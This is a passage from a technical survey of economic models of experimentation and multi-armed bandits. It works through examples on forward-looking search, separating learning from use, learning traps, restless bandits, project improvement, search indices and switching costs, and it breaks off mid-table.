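The search can also end badly. If the option 1.5 steps away is 6 above the target, the best choice further to the right has an expected loss of 5.75, so the next agent and everyone after her go back to the old option, with its loss of 4. In a related model of how governments choose policies, Callander (2011) finds in *Searching for Good Policies* that trial and error often leads to good policies but can get stuck at arbitrarily bad ones. Callander and Matouschek point out in *The Risk of Failure* that a series of short-lived agents can be seen as one long-lived agent who considers only the present. An agent who also considered the future might accept an expected loss of 5.75 for a while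 in the hope of finding an option with a loss well below 4.

### A searcher who looks ahead

Wong (2025) solves the problem for such an agent in *Forward-looking experimentation of correlated alternatives*. The agent starts at the left end of the line and explores to the right. At every moment she receives the payoff of the option she is using. Exploring new options has an extra cost that rises more than proportionally with her speed, but she can return to any earlier option for free. In Wong's main application, a firm tries out larger and larger sizes to find the most profitable one.

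The firm could in principle need to remember everything it has tried. Wong simplifies the problem in several steps:

1. All unexplored options lie beyond the newest one, and on a Brownian path only the newest payoff helps to predict them. The agent therefore needs to know just two numbers, the payoff of the newest option and that of the best one so far.
2. If both numbers rose by the same amount, exploring and returning would both become more valuable by that amount, so her choice would not change. Only the gap between the two numbers matters. Wong calls it the drawdown.
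3. Once she returns to the best option she learns nothing new, so she faces the same choice at every later moment and stays there for good.
4. A larger drawdown makes exploring more expensive, since she gives up the best known payoff in the meantime. It also makes exploring less promising, since the path has further to climb before it reaches a new best. There is therefore a fixed drawdown at which she should stop and return to the best option.

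Suppose that payoffs have no upward or downward trend, their variance grows by 1 per unit of distance, exploring at speed v costs v²/2 a year, and the discount rate is 0.1. Solving Wong's equations then gives a critical drawdown of about 2.6. If the agent starts at a payoff of 0 and payoffs soon drop to −1.5, she continues, because the drawdown is only 1.5. If payoffs then climb to 4 and fall again, she stops when they reach 1.4 and returns to the option worth 4, even though she kept exploring at −1.5 earlier. On average, she settles on an option 2.6 better than the one she started with. A short-lived agent would never explore here, because no new option has a higher expected payoff than the best known one.

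Wong finds that the agent explores faster as the drawdown grows. In this example, her speed is 1.7 when the newest option is the best so far and 2.3 just before she stops. When the newest payoff falls by 1, the cost of exploring rises by 1 a year, but the value of continuing falls by less than 1 because she can always go back to an earlier option. She therefore has more reason to finish exploring sooner. She tolerates a larger drawdown if she is more patient, if exploring costs less or if payoffs vary more. More variation helps her because she can keep the best outcome and ignore the rest.

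Even if growth has no effect on profits on average, firms that settle at large sizes will tend to be more profitable, since they kept growing only as long as it went well. Someone who compared large and small firms after they had settled could wrongly conclude that growth raises profits.

In *Contiguous Search* (Urgun and Yariv, 2024), the agent receives a payoff only when she ends her search. She searches along a Brownian path, where a poor result predicts more poor results nearby, so she stops when things look bad enough. If the options were independent, a poor result would not help her predict the next one, and she would search until she found something good enough. Urgun and Yariv compare their model to the search for oil, where a series of wells much worse than the best one is a reason to stop drilling in that direction.

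Wong's solution depends on the agent exploring the line without gaps. Wong argues that the agent loses nothing by doing so if the cost of exploring rises more than proportionally with distance, because the agent can reach a distant option in small steps and learn more on the way. If one large jump costs less than many small steps, the agent may leave gaps and has to keep track of the payoffs at the edges of each one. The problem becomes harder when options differ in several ways. Bardhi and Callander (2026) find in *Recombinant Search* that predicting the success of a new combination of ideas generally requires taking into account every idea already explored.

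Even when the full problem is too hard to solve, the searcher may be able to rule out many options. Malladi and colleagues assume that the options lie on a line, that the payoffs of neighboring options differ by at most a known amount, and that she pays a fixed cost to inspect any option. They prove that she should never inspect an option that cannot beat her best find so far. Suppose neighboring prizes differ by at most 5 cents and her best find is 80 cents. If she then finds a prize of 30 cents, she can skip the ten positions on either side of it, because none of them can be worth more than 80. Inspecting them would give her some information about positions further away, but she can learn more by looking elsewhere. To apply this rule, she needs to know only the limit on how much neighbors can differ, not a full prior.

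### When one can ignore the correlation

Correlation affects the best policy only if news about one project would change what the agent does with another. Suppose the director's lines A and B share a cause, but she treats them as independent. She still alternates between them, as she should, but she gives up after 17.9 years instead of 11.5, which lowers her value from 1.73 to 1.71, or about 1 percent. If exactly one line is right and she again treats them as independent, she gives up after 17.9 years when she should have continued, and loses less than 2 percent of her value. A success on A would also change her belief in B, but not what she does, because she would stay with A anyway.

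In two of the models, an agent loses nothing by ignoring the correlation. One is Klein and Rady's model when the safe payoff is high, since a failure on one project never makes the other worth trying. The other is a version of the Brownian model by Umberto Garfagnini and Bruno Strulovici, in which agents live for two periods and payoffs have no trend. Wong points out that such an agent explores at most once before settling, so she can't use the first result to guide a later search, and can rank the options by their Gittins indices as if they were independent.

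The loss from treating projects as independent can be large when many of them depend on the same thing. Suppose the director has ten doubtful lines that all rest on one theory, and her belief in the theory is 0.2. She should work on them for two years in total and then return to the reliable line. This plan gives her an expected payoff of 1.04 a year. If she treats the lines as independent, she spends two years on each, or twenty in total. Her expected payoff is then 0.70 a year, which is less than she would get by staying on the reliable line throughout.

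## When one can learn about a project without using it

In the pilot example, the director worked on one line to learn about another. People can often learn about an option without working on it or anything like it, which the standard model rules out. A government can study a new policy while it keeps the old one, an investor can research shares she doesn't own, and an employee can ask about jobs at other firms.

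### One unit of use and one unit of attention

Lizzeri and colleagues separate using a project from learning about it. Their agent faces two independent projects and at every moment has one unit of use and one unit of attention. She earns, but doesn't see, the payoff of the project she uses. The project she studies may produce conclusive news, which arrives at a known, constant rate per unit of attention. A fixed share q of her attention must go to the project she is using. If q is 1, she can learn only about that project, as in the standard model. If q is 0, use and attention are fully separate. For values in between, she learns something about a project by using it but can also study the other one.

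If one project is safe, the agent has nothing to learn about it, so she should give the risky project all the attention she can. She still has to decide which project to use.

Using the doubtful line for another moment still costs the director s − gp a year in expected payoff, but the benefit is smaller than in the standard model, for two reasons. She could study the line with a share 1 − q of her attention while using the reliable one, so using the doubtful line adds only qpL to the rate at which she expects news. Each piece of good news is also worth less, because she would probably have learned the same thing later. Its value falls from (g − s)/r to (g − s)/(r + (1 − q)L). She is indifferent when

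s − gp = qpL(g − s)/(r + (1 − q)L)

and solving for p gives

cutoff belief = s(r + (1 − q)L) / ((r + L)g − qLs)

This is the standard cutoff when q = 1 and the myopic cutoff, s/g, when q = 0. The table uses the running example with good news.

| Share of attention tied to use | Cutoff belief | Silent years before using the reliable line | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 9.0 | 1.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 6.9 | 1.67 |
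| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 1.69 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 4.4 | 1.72 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 1.74 |

As in the standard model, the cutoff depends only on the faster of the two rates at which good and bad news arrive. In the standard bad-news model, a director who starts below the cutoff never tries the doubtful line. But with full separation, a director whose belief is 0.2 uses the reliable line while studying the doubtful one. If she hears no bad news for 3.5 years, her belief reaches one third and she starts using the doubtful line.

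### What separation is worth

Full separation raises the director's expected payoff from 1.64 to 1.74, out of the 2 she could expect if she knew the truth. If the idea is right, she does slightly worse, earning 2.76 a year instead of 2.86. She stops using the line after 3.5 years, when half of all right ideas have yet to produce news, and then earns 1 a year until the news comes, which takes another five years on average. If the idea is wrong, she earns 0.71 a year instead of 0.41, because she stops 5.5 years sooner. She can stop early because she can still find out that the idea was right and come back.

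The gain from separation is largest when the director is moderately patient. In the example it is 0.10 at a discount rate of 0.1, peaks at about 0.11 when the rate is near 0.05, and falls to 0.01 at a rate of either 0.001 or 0.5. A very patient director loses little by spending years on a wrong idea, so she gains little from being able to learn about it without working on it. A very impatient one cares mostly about this year's payoff, and she would choose the line with the higher expected payoff whether or not she could study the other. The speed of news has the same effect, because only the ratio of the discount rate to the arrival rate matters. If news is very fast, she learns the truth soon even without separation, and if it is very slow, separation gives her little information to act on.

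The gain also depends on the prior. With good news, Lizzeri and colleagues find that the gain peaks between the standard cutoff and the myopic one. In that range, an agent in the standard model uses the worse-looking project only to learn about it. At a prior of 0.2, separation raises the director's expected payoff from 1.04 to 1.27. With bad news, the gain peaks at the standard cutoff and disappears above the myopic one. At a prior of 0.5, she would use and study the doubtful line anyway, so she expects 1.83 with or without separation.

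In the standard model, the director does better with bad news than with good news at every belief above the cutoff. With full separation, this is true only above the myopic cutoff. At a belief of 0.2, she expects 1.27 with good news and 1.19 with bad news, because she is already using the reliable line and bad news about the other line would only confirm that choice.

Partial separation can bring no benefit. Suppose news is balanced and her belief is 0.25. If at least half of her attention must go to the line she uses, she uses the doubtful line until bad news comes, and her expected payoff is 1.25 whatever the exact share. If the share is below one half, she switches to the reliable line and her expected payoff rises, reaching 1.33 with full separation.

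### Why she eventually finds the best project

In the standard model, the director abandons one in six right ideas and never learns that they were right. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that if the agent can give even a small share of her attention to a project she isn't using, she ends up using the best project.

Their proof compares what she earns now with what she could earn later. As she learns, the expected payoff of the project that looks best to her cannot fall on average, and it can never exceed what she would get with full knowledge, so it must level off. Suppose it levelled off below the full-knowledge payoff. She could then keep using the project that looks best, giving up nothing, and spend her spare attention studying every project until she was almost certain which was best. From then on she would earn nearly the full-knowledge payoff. However heavily she discounts, this plan would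 eventually beat one under which her payoff had stopped rising. If only a tenth of her attention is free, the plan takes ten times as long, but the argument is the same.

The argument works because studying the doubtful line doesn't reduce the director's payoff. If it reduced her payoff by 0.1 a year, she would stop when her belief in the line fell to 1/40, where the expected value of news no longer makes up for the loss. Starting from even odds, she would reach that point after 18.3 years without news. She would again abandon some right ideas for good, though only one in 39 of them.

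Free attention may also matter when several people experiment together. NBER's *Collaborative Research*, a summary of the research project's findings, reports that teams with free attention experiment efficiently, whereas in the standard model each member leaves too much of the work to the others.

### Which of two risky projects to study

If both projects are risky and learning is completely separate from use, the agent always uses the project with the higher current expected payoff. Choosing which to study is harder. Information helps her only if it changes which project she uses, so she looks for bad news about the project in use or good news about the other.

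The laboratory in the earlier example has two doubtful lines and no reliable one. Line A is worth 3 a year if right, line B is worth 2 if right, and the director gives each a probability of 0.5 of being right. She uses A, which is worth 1.5 a year on average, compared with 1 for B. News about whichever line she studies arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year.

With balanced news, she should study A. If she does, she can expect bad news at a rate of 0.1 a year, and it would move her from a worthless line to one worth 1 on average. If she studied B, she could expect good news at the same rate, but it would raise her payoff only from 1.5 to 2. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that with balanced news the agent should study the project with the higher score, where the scores are

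- for the project in use: arrival rate × (1 − belief in it)
- for the other project: arrival rate × (1 − expected payoff of the project in use ÷ payoff of the other if good), or zero if this is negative

Here the scores are 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. They don't include the discount rate, so a patient director and an impatient one would study the same line. Her beliefs don't change while no news arrives, so she keeps studying that line until some does.

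A higher belief in a project can be a reason to stop studying it, which never happens in the standard model. Suppose news about B arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year instead of 0.2. A director whose belief in B is 0.8 uses B and also studies it, because B's score is 0.1 and A's is 0.093. If her belief in B were 0.9, she would still use B, but she should study A, because B's score would be 0.05 and A's would be 0.08.

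If only good news can arrive, again at a rate of 0.2 a year for both lines, the director should use A and study B. Good news about A would not change what she does, and a lack of news about A would change it only after 3.5 years, when her belief in A had fallen to one third. Good news about B would immediately raise her payoff from 1.5 to 2. She would then use B and study A, and return to A if it proved right. In the standard model, she would use B permanently after a breakthrough on it.

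She never turns her attention to A, even as the lack of news about B makes her more pessimistic about B. Suppose that bad news about A is also possible. That news would lead her to choose B, so its value falls as B looks worse, in the same proportion as the chance of good news about B. Her reasons to study the two lines therefore weaken together, and the balance between them doesn't change.

She may, however, switch from studying A to studying B. Suppose right ideas produce breakthroughs at 0.2 a year and wrong ones produce refutations at 0.1, and that her belief in A starts at 0.6. A refutation of A would arrive at an expected rate of 0.04 a year and be worth 1, while a breakthrough on B would arrive at 0.1 a year but be worth only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, so she studies A. After 4.1 years without news, her belief in A is 0.5 and the two kinds of news are equally valuable. She then studies B while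 continuing to use A. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that when good news arrives faster than bad, the agent changes the project she studies at most once before any news comes. Any such change must be from the project in use to the other one, and must happen before the other looks as good.

Full separation differs most from the standard model when the two lines are identical. Suppose both are worth 3 if right, her belief in each is 0.5, and only good news can arrive. In the standard model she constantly switches between them to keep their indices equal, which in continuous time means splitting her time equally. With full separation she picks one line to use and the other to study, and keeps to both choices until news arrives. Hearing no news about the line she studies only makes her more confident in the one she uses. Her expected payoff is 2.00, compared with 1.88 in the standard model and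 a maximum possible 2.25. She may never learn whether the line she uses is right, but she doesn't need to, because she will eventually find out if the other line is right.

With bad news, separating learning from use can lead to more switching rather than less. Suppose her belief in B is 0.8, her belief in A is 0.3, and refutations of a wrong idea arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. In the standard model she starts with B because its Gittins index is 1.85, compared with 1.69 for A. If B is right, she stays with it and never learns anything about A.

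With full separation, the director may study B at first, but not forever. The longer B goes without a refutation, the less likely one is ever to come, while A could still turn out to be better. Lizzeri and colleagues show that when bad news arrives faster than good, an agent who starts by studying the lower-paying project eventually switches to the higher-paying one, and an agent studying the higher-paying one continues until news arrives. If the director used B and studied A from the start, she would start using A after 4.9 years without a refutation. This plan may not be the best one, but its expected payoff is 1.77, compared with 1.72 in the standard model.

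### Why no index can guide exploration

The choice of which project to use still follows an index, since the agent simply compares expected payoffs. Lizzeri and colleagues show that no index can tell her which project to study. Their proof uses three projects with balanced news, and these numbers satisfy its conditions:

| | Payoff if good | Belief | Expected payoff now | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
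| Long shot | 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Favorite | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Quick test | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose the agent has only two of these projects at a time.

- With the long shot and the favorite, she uses the favorite and studies the long shot. The scores are 0.12 for the long shot and 0.04 for the favorite.
- With the favorite and the quick test, she uses and studies the favorite. The quick test can never pay more than 1.5, so no news about it would make her leave a project with an expected payoff of 1.6.
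- With the quick test and the long shot, she uses and studies the quick test, whose score is 0.4 against 0.155.

No index works here, because it would have to rank the long shot above the favorite, the favorite above the quick test, and the quick test above the long shot. Unlike a Gittins index, the value of studying a project depends on what the agent would otherwise use. News about the quick test is useless to an agent who has the favorite, but very useful to one whose only alternative is the long shot.

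### How much depends on the news process

Apart from separating use and attention, the model keeps the standard assumptions of independent projects, conclusive news and constant, known arrival rates.

With a safe project and full separation, the director's best policy is to use whichever line has the higher expected payoff now and study the doubtful one. This policy is best whether news comes in one step or two, and whether or not it is conclusive. The cutoff of one third does not depend on the arrival rate, although she still needs to know the rate to update her belief correctly. With hidden steps, she no longer has to ask whether a trial would last long enough to be worth starting, because she gives up nothing by starting to study.

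The proof that the decision-maker eventually finds the best project covers any number of projects and any pattern of payoffs, as long as enough study would reveal which is best. Correlation between projects should not prevent her from finding it, since it only lets her learn more from each result.

The limit of one switch before news is more fragile. It depends on the agent's reasons to study the two projects weakening equally fast, which requires a known arrival rate. If the director didn't know how fast a right idea in line B would produce news, a lack of news would lower the rate she expects by more than it lowers her belief in B. She might then turn back to A, which she never does when the rate is known. With inconclusive news, every result could shift her attention again.

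### Pausing work to find out

Separation is less attractive if the agent has to stop work to investigate. *Learning While Experimenting* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2020) extends the standard model by letting the agent suspend the risky project and pay for direct information about whether it is good.

They find two uses for such a pause. An agent who has become pessimistic may look for proof that the project is good, as a last effort before abandoning it. Suppose the director can pause to run a study that pays her 0.6 a year and confirms a right idea at the rate 0.2, the same rate at which work on the line would produce a breakthrough. The line itself pays 3p a year on average, so the study becomes the better way to learn once her belief falls below 0.2, which takes 6.9 years without a breakthrough. The study pays 0.4 a year less than the reliable line, and it is worth continuing until her belief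 falls to 0.1. If it doesn't confirm the idea, she gives up after another 4.1 years. Without the study, she would have given up when her belief fell to 1/7.

An agent who is still optimistic may instead pause to look for proof that the project is bad, to guard against years of wasted work. In the running example, if the idea is wrong, the director gets only 0.41 a year under the standard plan, compared with 1 if the idea were refuted immediately.

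Damiano and colleagues also find that a higher reward from the risky project widens the range of beliefs at which the agent prefers gathering information to working on it, although a larger reward might be expected to keep her working.

### Learning traps

An agent finds the best project only if she lives long enough to care about what she will learn. In the bad-news example, the laboratory uses B with a belief of 0.8 and has a belief of 0.3 in A. Suppose that a new director takes over every year, inherits her predecessors' knowledge and cares only about her own year. A year of studying A without bad news would raise the belief in it from 0.3 to 0.34, which is far too low for anyone to use it. Each director therefore studies B, because a refutation of B could change what she does. If B is right, nobody ever studies A. A single long-lived director would eventually study A, even if she were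 very impatient, because the gain from studying B shrinks toward zero.

Liang and Mu study this problem in *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018), using a model where people choose among sources of information instead of projects. Each person in turn takes one reading from a source of her choice, sees all earlier readings and then estimates an unknown quantity. She cares only about how accurate her own estimate is.

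Their main example has three sources, which one can think of as two instruments and a calibration test. The plain instrument shows the quantity plus random noise. The sensitive instrument shows three times the quantity, plus an unknown constant bias, plus noise. The calibration test shows only the bias plus noise. Each source's noise has a variance of 1.

Taking one reading from each of the last two sources and subtracting one from the other removes the bias. The difference is three times the quantity plus noise with variance 2, so dividing it by three gives an estimate with error variance 2/9, compared with 1/2 for two readings from the plain instrument. In the long run, using the sensitive instrument and the calibration test equally often gives the same accuracy as the plain instrument with fewer than half as many readings.

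But if the variance of the bias is above 8 at the start, nobody will do this. The first person then learns less about the quantity from one reading of the sensitive instrument than from one reading of the plain instrument, and she learns nothing about it from the calibration test, so she uses the plain instrument. Her reading leaves the bias as uncertain as before, so everyone after her makes the same choice. The group learns at less than half the speed it could, even though everybody sees all the evidence and interprets it correctly.

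The loss can be arbitrarily large. If the sensitive instrument showed thirty times the quantity instead of three, the group would take 225 times as many readings as necessary. But the trap would then hold only if the variance of the bias were above 899.

Liang and Mu find that whether people can get trapped depends on how many sources it takes to learn the quantity. The example has two unknowns, the quantity and the bias, but the plain instrument alone is enough to learn the quantity, so people can use it forever without learning the bias. Without the plain instrument, they would have to use both of the other sources. They would then learn the bias too, and would end up using the two sources equally often, which is optimal. More generally, if learning the quantity always takes as many sources as there are unknowns, short-lived people end up choosing sources in the best long-run proportions,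 whatever their prior. If fewer sources are enough, there are usually some priors that leave people stuck on a worse set.

The right kind of free information can break a trap. A single free calibration reading would bring the variance of the bias below 1, so the next person would choose the sensitive instrument, and later people would find it worthwhile to calibrate it further. Another reading from the plain instrument would change nothing. Liang and Mu also suggest rewarding people for estimates based on information they gather over many periods. Two periods would be enough in this example, since someone who could take two readings before estimating would take one from the sensitive instrument and one from the calibration test.

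## When projects change, new ones appear or switching costs something

So far, the director's knowledge has kept its value because the lines of research never changed, even while she worked on others. She has also chosen from a fixed list of lines and switched between them at no cost. The Gittins theorem relies on all of these assumptions, but laboratories improve their methods, think of new ideas and pay to move people and equipment.

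### Projects that change while nobody uses them

A restless bandit is a problem in which projects can change while the agent isn't using them. An abandoned technique may become workable because other people have built better instruments, and an idle machine may rust. Suppose a wrong idea in the running example becomes right at a rate of 0.02 a year, whether or not the director works on it, and a right idea stays right. Her belief in the doubtful line now rises while she works on the reliable one, so if she leaves the doubtful line, she may now come back to it.

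Her best policy is to work full time on the doubtful line until her belief falls to 0.24, which takes 8.4 years if no news arrives. She then spends 42 percent of her time on it until news arrives. This keeps her belief at 0.24, because the lack of news lowers it as fast as the line's improvement raises it. In the standard model she would work on the line full time until her belief fell to 1/7. Here she cuts back earlier because she can earn the reliable payoff while the doubtful line improves on its own.

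Nobody knows the best policy in general for several restless projects. In 1988 Peter Whittle proposed an index that treats each project separately. The index is the safe payoff that would make the agent indifferent between using the project now and leaving it for the moment, given that it keeps changing while she is away. At the prior, this index is 2.05 for the doubtful line, compared with a Gittins index of 2.25 for a line that stays frozen, because a project that will improve by itself is less urgent.

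Whittle's index makes sense only if raising the safe payoff never makes the agent start using a project she would otherwise not use. Projects with this property are called "indexable". Bose, Magdalinos and Makris (2021) note in *Learning with endogenous information* that restless problems in general lack an optimal index policy. Even when projects are indexable, the index rule may be only approximately optimal.

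Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, found a class of restless projects for which the Gittins index still works. Their agent chooses between a known option and an unknown one. Her skill at the unknown option grows while she uses it and decays while she doesn't. For instance, a student who does today's homework finds tomorrow's lesson easier.

They prove that the agent should try the unknown option first, if at all, and switch at most once. If a plan puts a period on the known option before a period on the unknown one, the agent can swap the two without loss. She then gets the information sooner and her skill doesn't decay while she waits, and the known option doesn't deteriorate in the meantime. Since she never returns to the unknown option after leaving it, any decay after that point doesn't affect when she should leave. If the doubtful line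 in the running example decayed whenever the director was away, her cutoff would still be 1/7.

Growing skill does affect the decision, because the student must consider both her belief in her ability and how much she has practised. Once she gives up, her belief stays the same but her skill decays, so she moves further from the point at which she would resume. Fryer and Harms infer that few students are close to indifferent at any time. Small incentives will therefore do little unless they reach students who are about to give up, and the longer help is delayed, the larger it must be. These conclusions assume that students correctly weigh the future value of practice, a strong assumption about children.

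### A market that keeps shifting

When the environment changes, old information becomes less reliable, which is a reason to experiment again, but new information will also soon be out of date, which is a reason not to. In *Optimal Experimentation in a Changing Environment* (1999), Keller and Rady studied a monopolist whose demand curve changes at random, and found two very different regimes. In one, the monopolist experiments boldly and tracks demand well. In the other, it experiments moderately, tracks demand poorly and eventually becomes "trapped" in one part of the range of possible actions. A small change in the discount rate or in how often demand shifts can move the monopolist from one regime to the other.

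Such a trap can arise with Harrison and colleagues' two demand formulas, which gave the same chance of a sale at a price of 1. Suppose that demand now switches between the formulas at random, equally often in each direction, so that the seller's belief drifts back toward one half when sales are uninformative. A seller who thinks only of the next customer charges 0.92 when she considers the formulas equally likely. As her belief in the second formula rises toward two thirds, her price rises toward 1 and her sales become less informative. Her belief never passes two thirds, so she never charges more than 1, although the best price is 1.33 half the time.

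*Market experimentation in a dynamic differentiated-goods duopoly* (Keller and Rady, 1999) found that two competing firms are most likely to experiment when the environment changes often, but not too often. Keskin and Zeevi (2015) constructed pricing policies for a seller that give less weight to older observations when demand changes smoothly, and policies that repeatedly test for a change when demand shifts in sudden bursts.

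In some changing environments, the agent learns no matter what it does. Bose and colleagues consider a firm that repeatedly meets opportunities to innovate and sees whether each is profitable before deciding whether to take it. The firm doesn't know how strongly its past decisions affect the quality of later opportunities, but it eventually learns this because opportunities keep arriving regardless of what it decides.

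### Projects that improve with work

The Gittins theorem allows a project to change while the agent is using it. But if work can turn a bad project good, the agent may never give up, however long she goes without news. Kudinova (2023), in *Exploration, Exploitation, Amelioration*, adds such improvement to the standard good-news model. For example, a firm using a new technology also adapts it to its needs. The agent learns that an improvement has succeeded only from a breakthrough.

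Suppose that the director's work on a wrong idea turns it into a right one at a rate of 0.04 a year, at no extra cost. Silence still lowers her belief p, at the rate 0.2p(1 − p), but her work now raises it at the rate 0.04(1 − p). The two effects cancel when p = 0.04 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2. Starting from even odds, her belief falls to 0.30 after nine silent years and 0.22 after twenty, but it never falls below 0.2.

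At a belief of 0.2, the director should continue with the doubtful line because staying is worth 1.29 a year, even though the line yields 0.6 a year on average and she can expect to wait another 25 years for a breakthrough. She should even start at any belief above 1/15, which is less than half the standard cutoff. If she starts between 1/15 and 0.2, she becomes more optimistic as the silence goes on, because at low beliefs she already expects silence and learns little from it.

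The table shows what happens at other rates of improvement, starting from even odds.

| Rate at which work turns a wrong idea right | Level toward which her belief moves | Silent years before leaving | Chance of ending without a breakthrough | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 58% | 1.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 11.1 | 52% | 1.69 |
| 0.028 | 0.14 | 31 | 24% | 1.83 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | never leaves | 0% | 1.85 |
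| 0.04 | 0.20 | never leaves | 0% | 1.93 |

Between 0.028 and 0.03, the level her belief moves toward passes the cutoff of 1/7. This makes little difference to the director, because the extra breakthroughs come decades later and she discounts them heavily. They may matter much more to someone who cares about the final outcome. Kudinova points out that such a person may prefer the agent not to know the truth. If the director knew that her idea was wrong, working on it until it became right would be worth only 0.86 a year to her, so she would drop it. If she doesn't know, she persists, and the idea eventually succeeds. By Good's theorem, free information cannot lower the expected payoff of the person who decides, but such information can hurt a sponsor with different aims.

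If improving the project costs something, the agent improves it only at intermediate beliefs. At high beliefs, the project probably needs no improvement. When improvement is slow, she also stops improving the project shortly before she gives it up, because she is unlikely to stay long enough to benefit. Kudinova finds that in bad-news models the agent's belief does not reverse direction while no news arrives, because silence and improvement both make her more optimistic.

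The index can also fail when the agent must choose between ways of working on a project. Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for “Arms”*, give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. The first project pays 1,000 once and then either 1 every period or 10 every period, with equal probability. The second can pay 100 once or 11 every period, and the agent must choose which when she starts it. She should begin with the first project. If it turns out to pay 10, she should take the 100 from the second project and then return to the first. If it pays 1, she should switch to the second and take 11 every period. Her best use of the second project depends on what she has learned about the first, so she cannot value the second by itself.

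### Looking for new projects

Fershtman and Pavan show that searching for new projects is an exception. The agent can give search its own index, as if it were another project, and do whatever has the highest index. The search index depends on the cost of searching, what the search may find and how the agent would use it, but not on what she has learned about the projects she already has. The result requires new projects to be independent of the old ones, apart from features that the agent sees as soon as she finds them.

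Suppose the director can search for a fresh idea at a cost of 3, as much as the reliable line yields in three years. The search takes no time and always finds one idea with an even chance of being right. Searching then has an index of 1.48. She should search when the index of her current line falls to this level, which happens after 5.6 years without news, when she believes the line has about a one-in-four chance of being right. She never uses the reliable line, and the option to search raises her expected payoff from 1.64 to 1.78.

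An agent who leaves a project to search for a new one never needs to return to it unless later searches are worse than earlier ones. Suppose, for example, that there is only one fresh idea to find. The director should still search for it at the same time as before, because Fershtman and Pavan prove that unless searches improve, she can decide whether to search as if she could search only once more. But after another 5.6 years without news on the new line, she should divide her time between it and the old line, and move to the reliable line only when her belief in each has fallen to 1/7.

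When there are many candidates to test, it makes sense to reject unpromising ones quickly. In *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-rich Regime*, Schmit, Shah and Johari (2018) consider a website with an endless list of possible changes to test, whose effects all come from one known prior. The aim is to find, as quickly as possible, a change that is almost certainly better than a given standard. The best policy tests one change at a time and never returns to a rejected one. It rejects changes that look mediocre even if they may meet the standard, because proving that they do would take too long. In simulations based on the batting averages of 5,721 baseball players, this policy made discoveries quickly. Conventional tests that seldom miss a good option can be very inefficient in this setting because they use too many observations on each candidate.

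A searcher may also be unsure how many candidates remain. Fershtman and Pavan apply their model to a city that looks for suppliers without knowing how many there are. Suppose the city thinks there are either two or ten, with equal probability, and each search finds each remaining supplier with probability one half. If the first search finds two, the probability that there are only two rises to 0.85. The city then expects only 1.2 more suppliers to remain, so it has much less reason to search again.

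New options may also arrive without a search, as when users of a website post more answers to a question. *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, studies a model in which up to one new option appears in each period and the agent wants to do nearly as well as someone who always uses the best one available. The agent has to ignore some new options, and may miss good ones, because trying them all would leave no time to use the best. Ghalme and colleagues prove that if the best option is equally likely to arrive at any time, total loss grows in proportion to time under every method. If the best option is likely to arrive early, the agent can make its average loss per period shrink toward zero by trying new options for a while and then ignoring later ones.

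### Options nobody has thought of

The city knows what kinds of supplier could appear and has a probability for each, even though it doesn't know who its future suppliers are. The search index requires only a prior like this one, which a Bayesian can hold over options she hasn't identified as long as she can list the ways they might turn out.

This is harder for ideas of a kind that nobody has yet conceived. The director can set aside some probability for "something else", but to update it by Bayes' rule, she needs to know how likely each piece of evidence would be if "something else" were true. She can't work that out for a hypothesis with no content. When an unforeseen idea does turn up, she has to decide how plausible it is and which of her old hypotheses should lose probability to it, and her earlier beliefs don't determine either answer.

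She can still estimate how often searches succeed from past searches, provided that new ideas are right about as often as past ones were. Her policy may depend heavily on that estimate. If a new idea were right with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5, a search would not be worth its cost of 3, and she should stay on her current line for the full nine years and then move to the reliable one, instead of leaving after 5.6 years to look for something new.

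### What a switching cost does to the index

A switching cost is easy to handle when there is one safe and one risky project. Suppose the director pays 1 each time she changes projects. She should switch from the safe project to the risky one only if her belief in the risky one is at least 0.28. She should then stay with it until her belief falls to 0.125, which takes 9.7 years without news if she starts at 0.5. When her belief is between 0.125 and 0.28, she should stay with whichever project she is already on.

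With more projects, the Gittins approach fails. Banks and Sundaram (1994), in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index*, let the index depend on whether a project is currently in use, since staying with a project avoids the switching cost. They prove that no such index gives the best policy in every problem, even if every switch has the same cost. This is because the cost of returning to a project matters only if the agent might want to return, which depends on the alternative.

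An example with a discount factor of 0.9 shows the conflict. Project X pays 1.02 a year and is free to resume after a break. Project Y pays 0.98 a year and costs 5 to resume. The agent is using one of them and can move to a single rival at a cost of 1.

- A steady rival pays 1.1 a year, so moving to it is worth 11 − 1 = 10. Staying on X is worth 10.2 and staying on Y is worth 9.8. The agent should stay on X but leave Y, so the index must rank X above Y.
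- An uncertain rival pays 3 a year with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, and one year reveals which. From X, trying it is worth 12.3, because the agent can return for free. From Y, it is worth only 8.5, because she would probably have to pay 5 to get back. She should leave X but stay on Y, so the index must rank Y above X.

A cost that the agent pays only the first time she uses a project causes no such conflict. Banks and Sundaram note that Weitzman's boxes have such a cost and still have an index. For ordinary switching costs, Asawa and Teneketzis proposed in 1996 to give each project two indices, one for continuing with it and one for switching to it. According to *A Faster Index Algorithm and a Computational Study for Bandits with Switching Costs*, these indices partially characterize the best policy, so they can guide the agent, but she can't rely on them to settle every choice.

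### Paying to keep an option open

An idle project may cost money even if the agent never returns to it. For example, a company may have to maintain special equipment or keep paying scientists who would otherwise leave. *Keeping Your Options Open* (Forand, 2015) studies an agent who has two risky projects and needs only one success. She pays to maintain whichever project is idle, unless she discards it for good. She should always work on the project that is more likely to be good if maintenance is free, but when it isn't, she may do better to start with the less promising one.

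In one of Forand's examples, the agent has three periods. A good project succeeds in a period of work with probability 0.4, and a success is worth 1 and ends the search. Each trial costs 0.06, and keeping an idle project costs 0.015 a period. Suppose her belief is 0.45 in project A and 0.32 in project B. She has three sensible plans:

| Plan if no trial succeeds | Chance of success | Expected net payoff |
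|---|---|---|
| A twice, then B | 38% | 0.200 |
| Discard B, then A three times | 35% | 0.201 |
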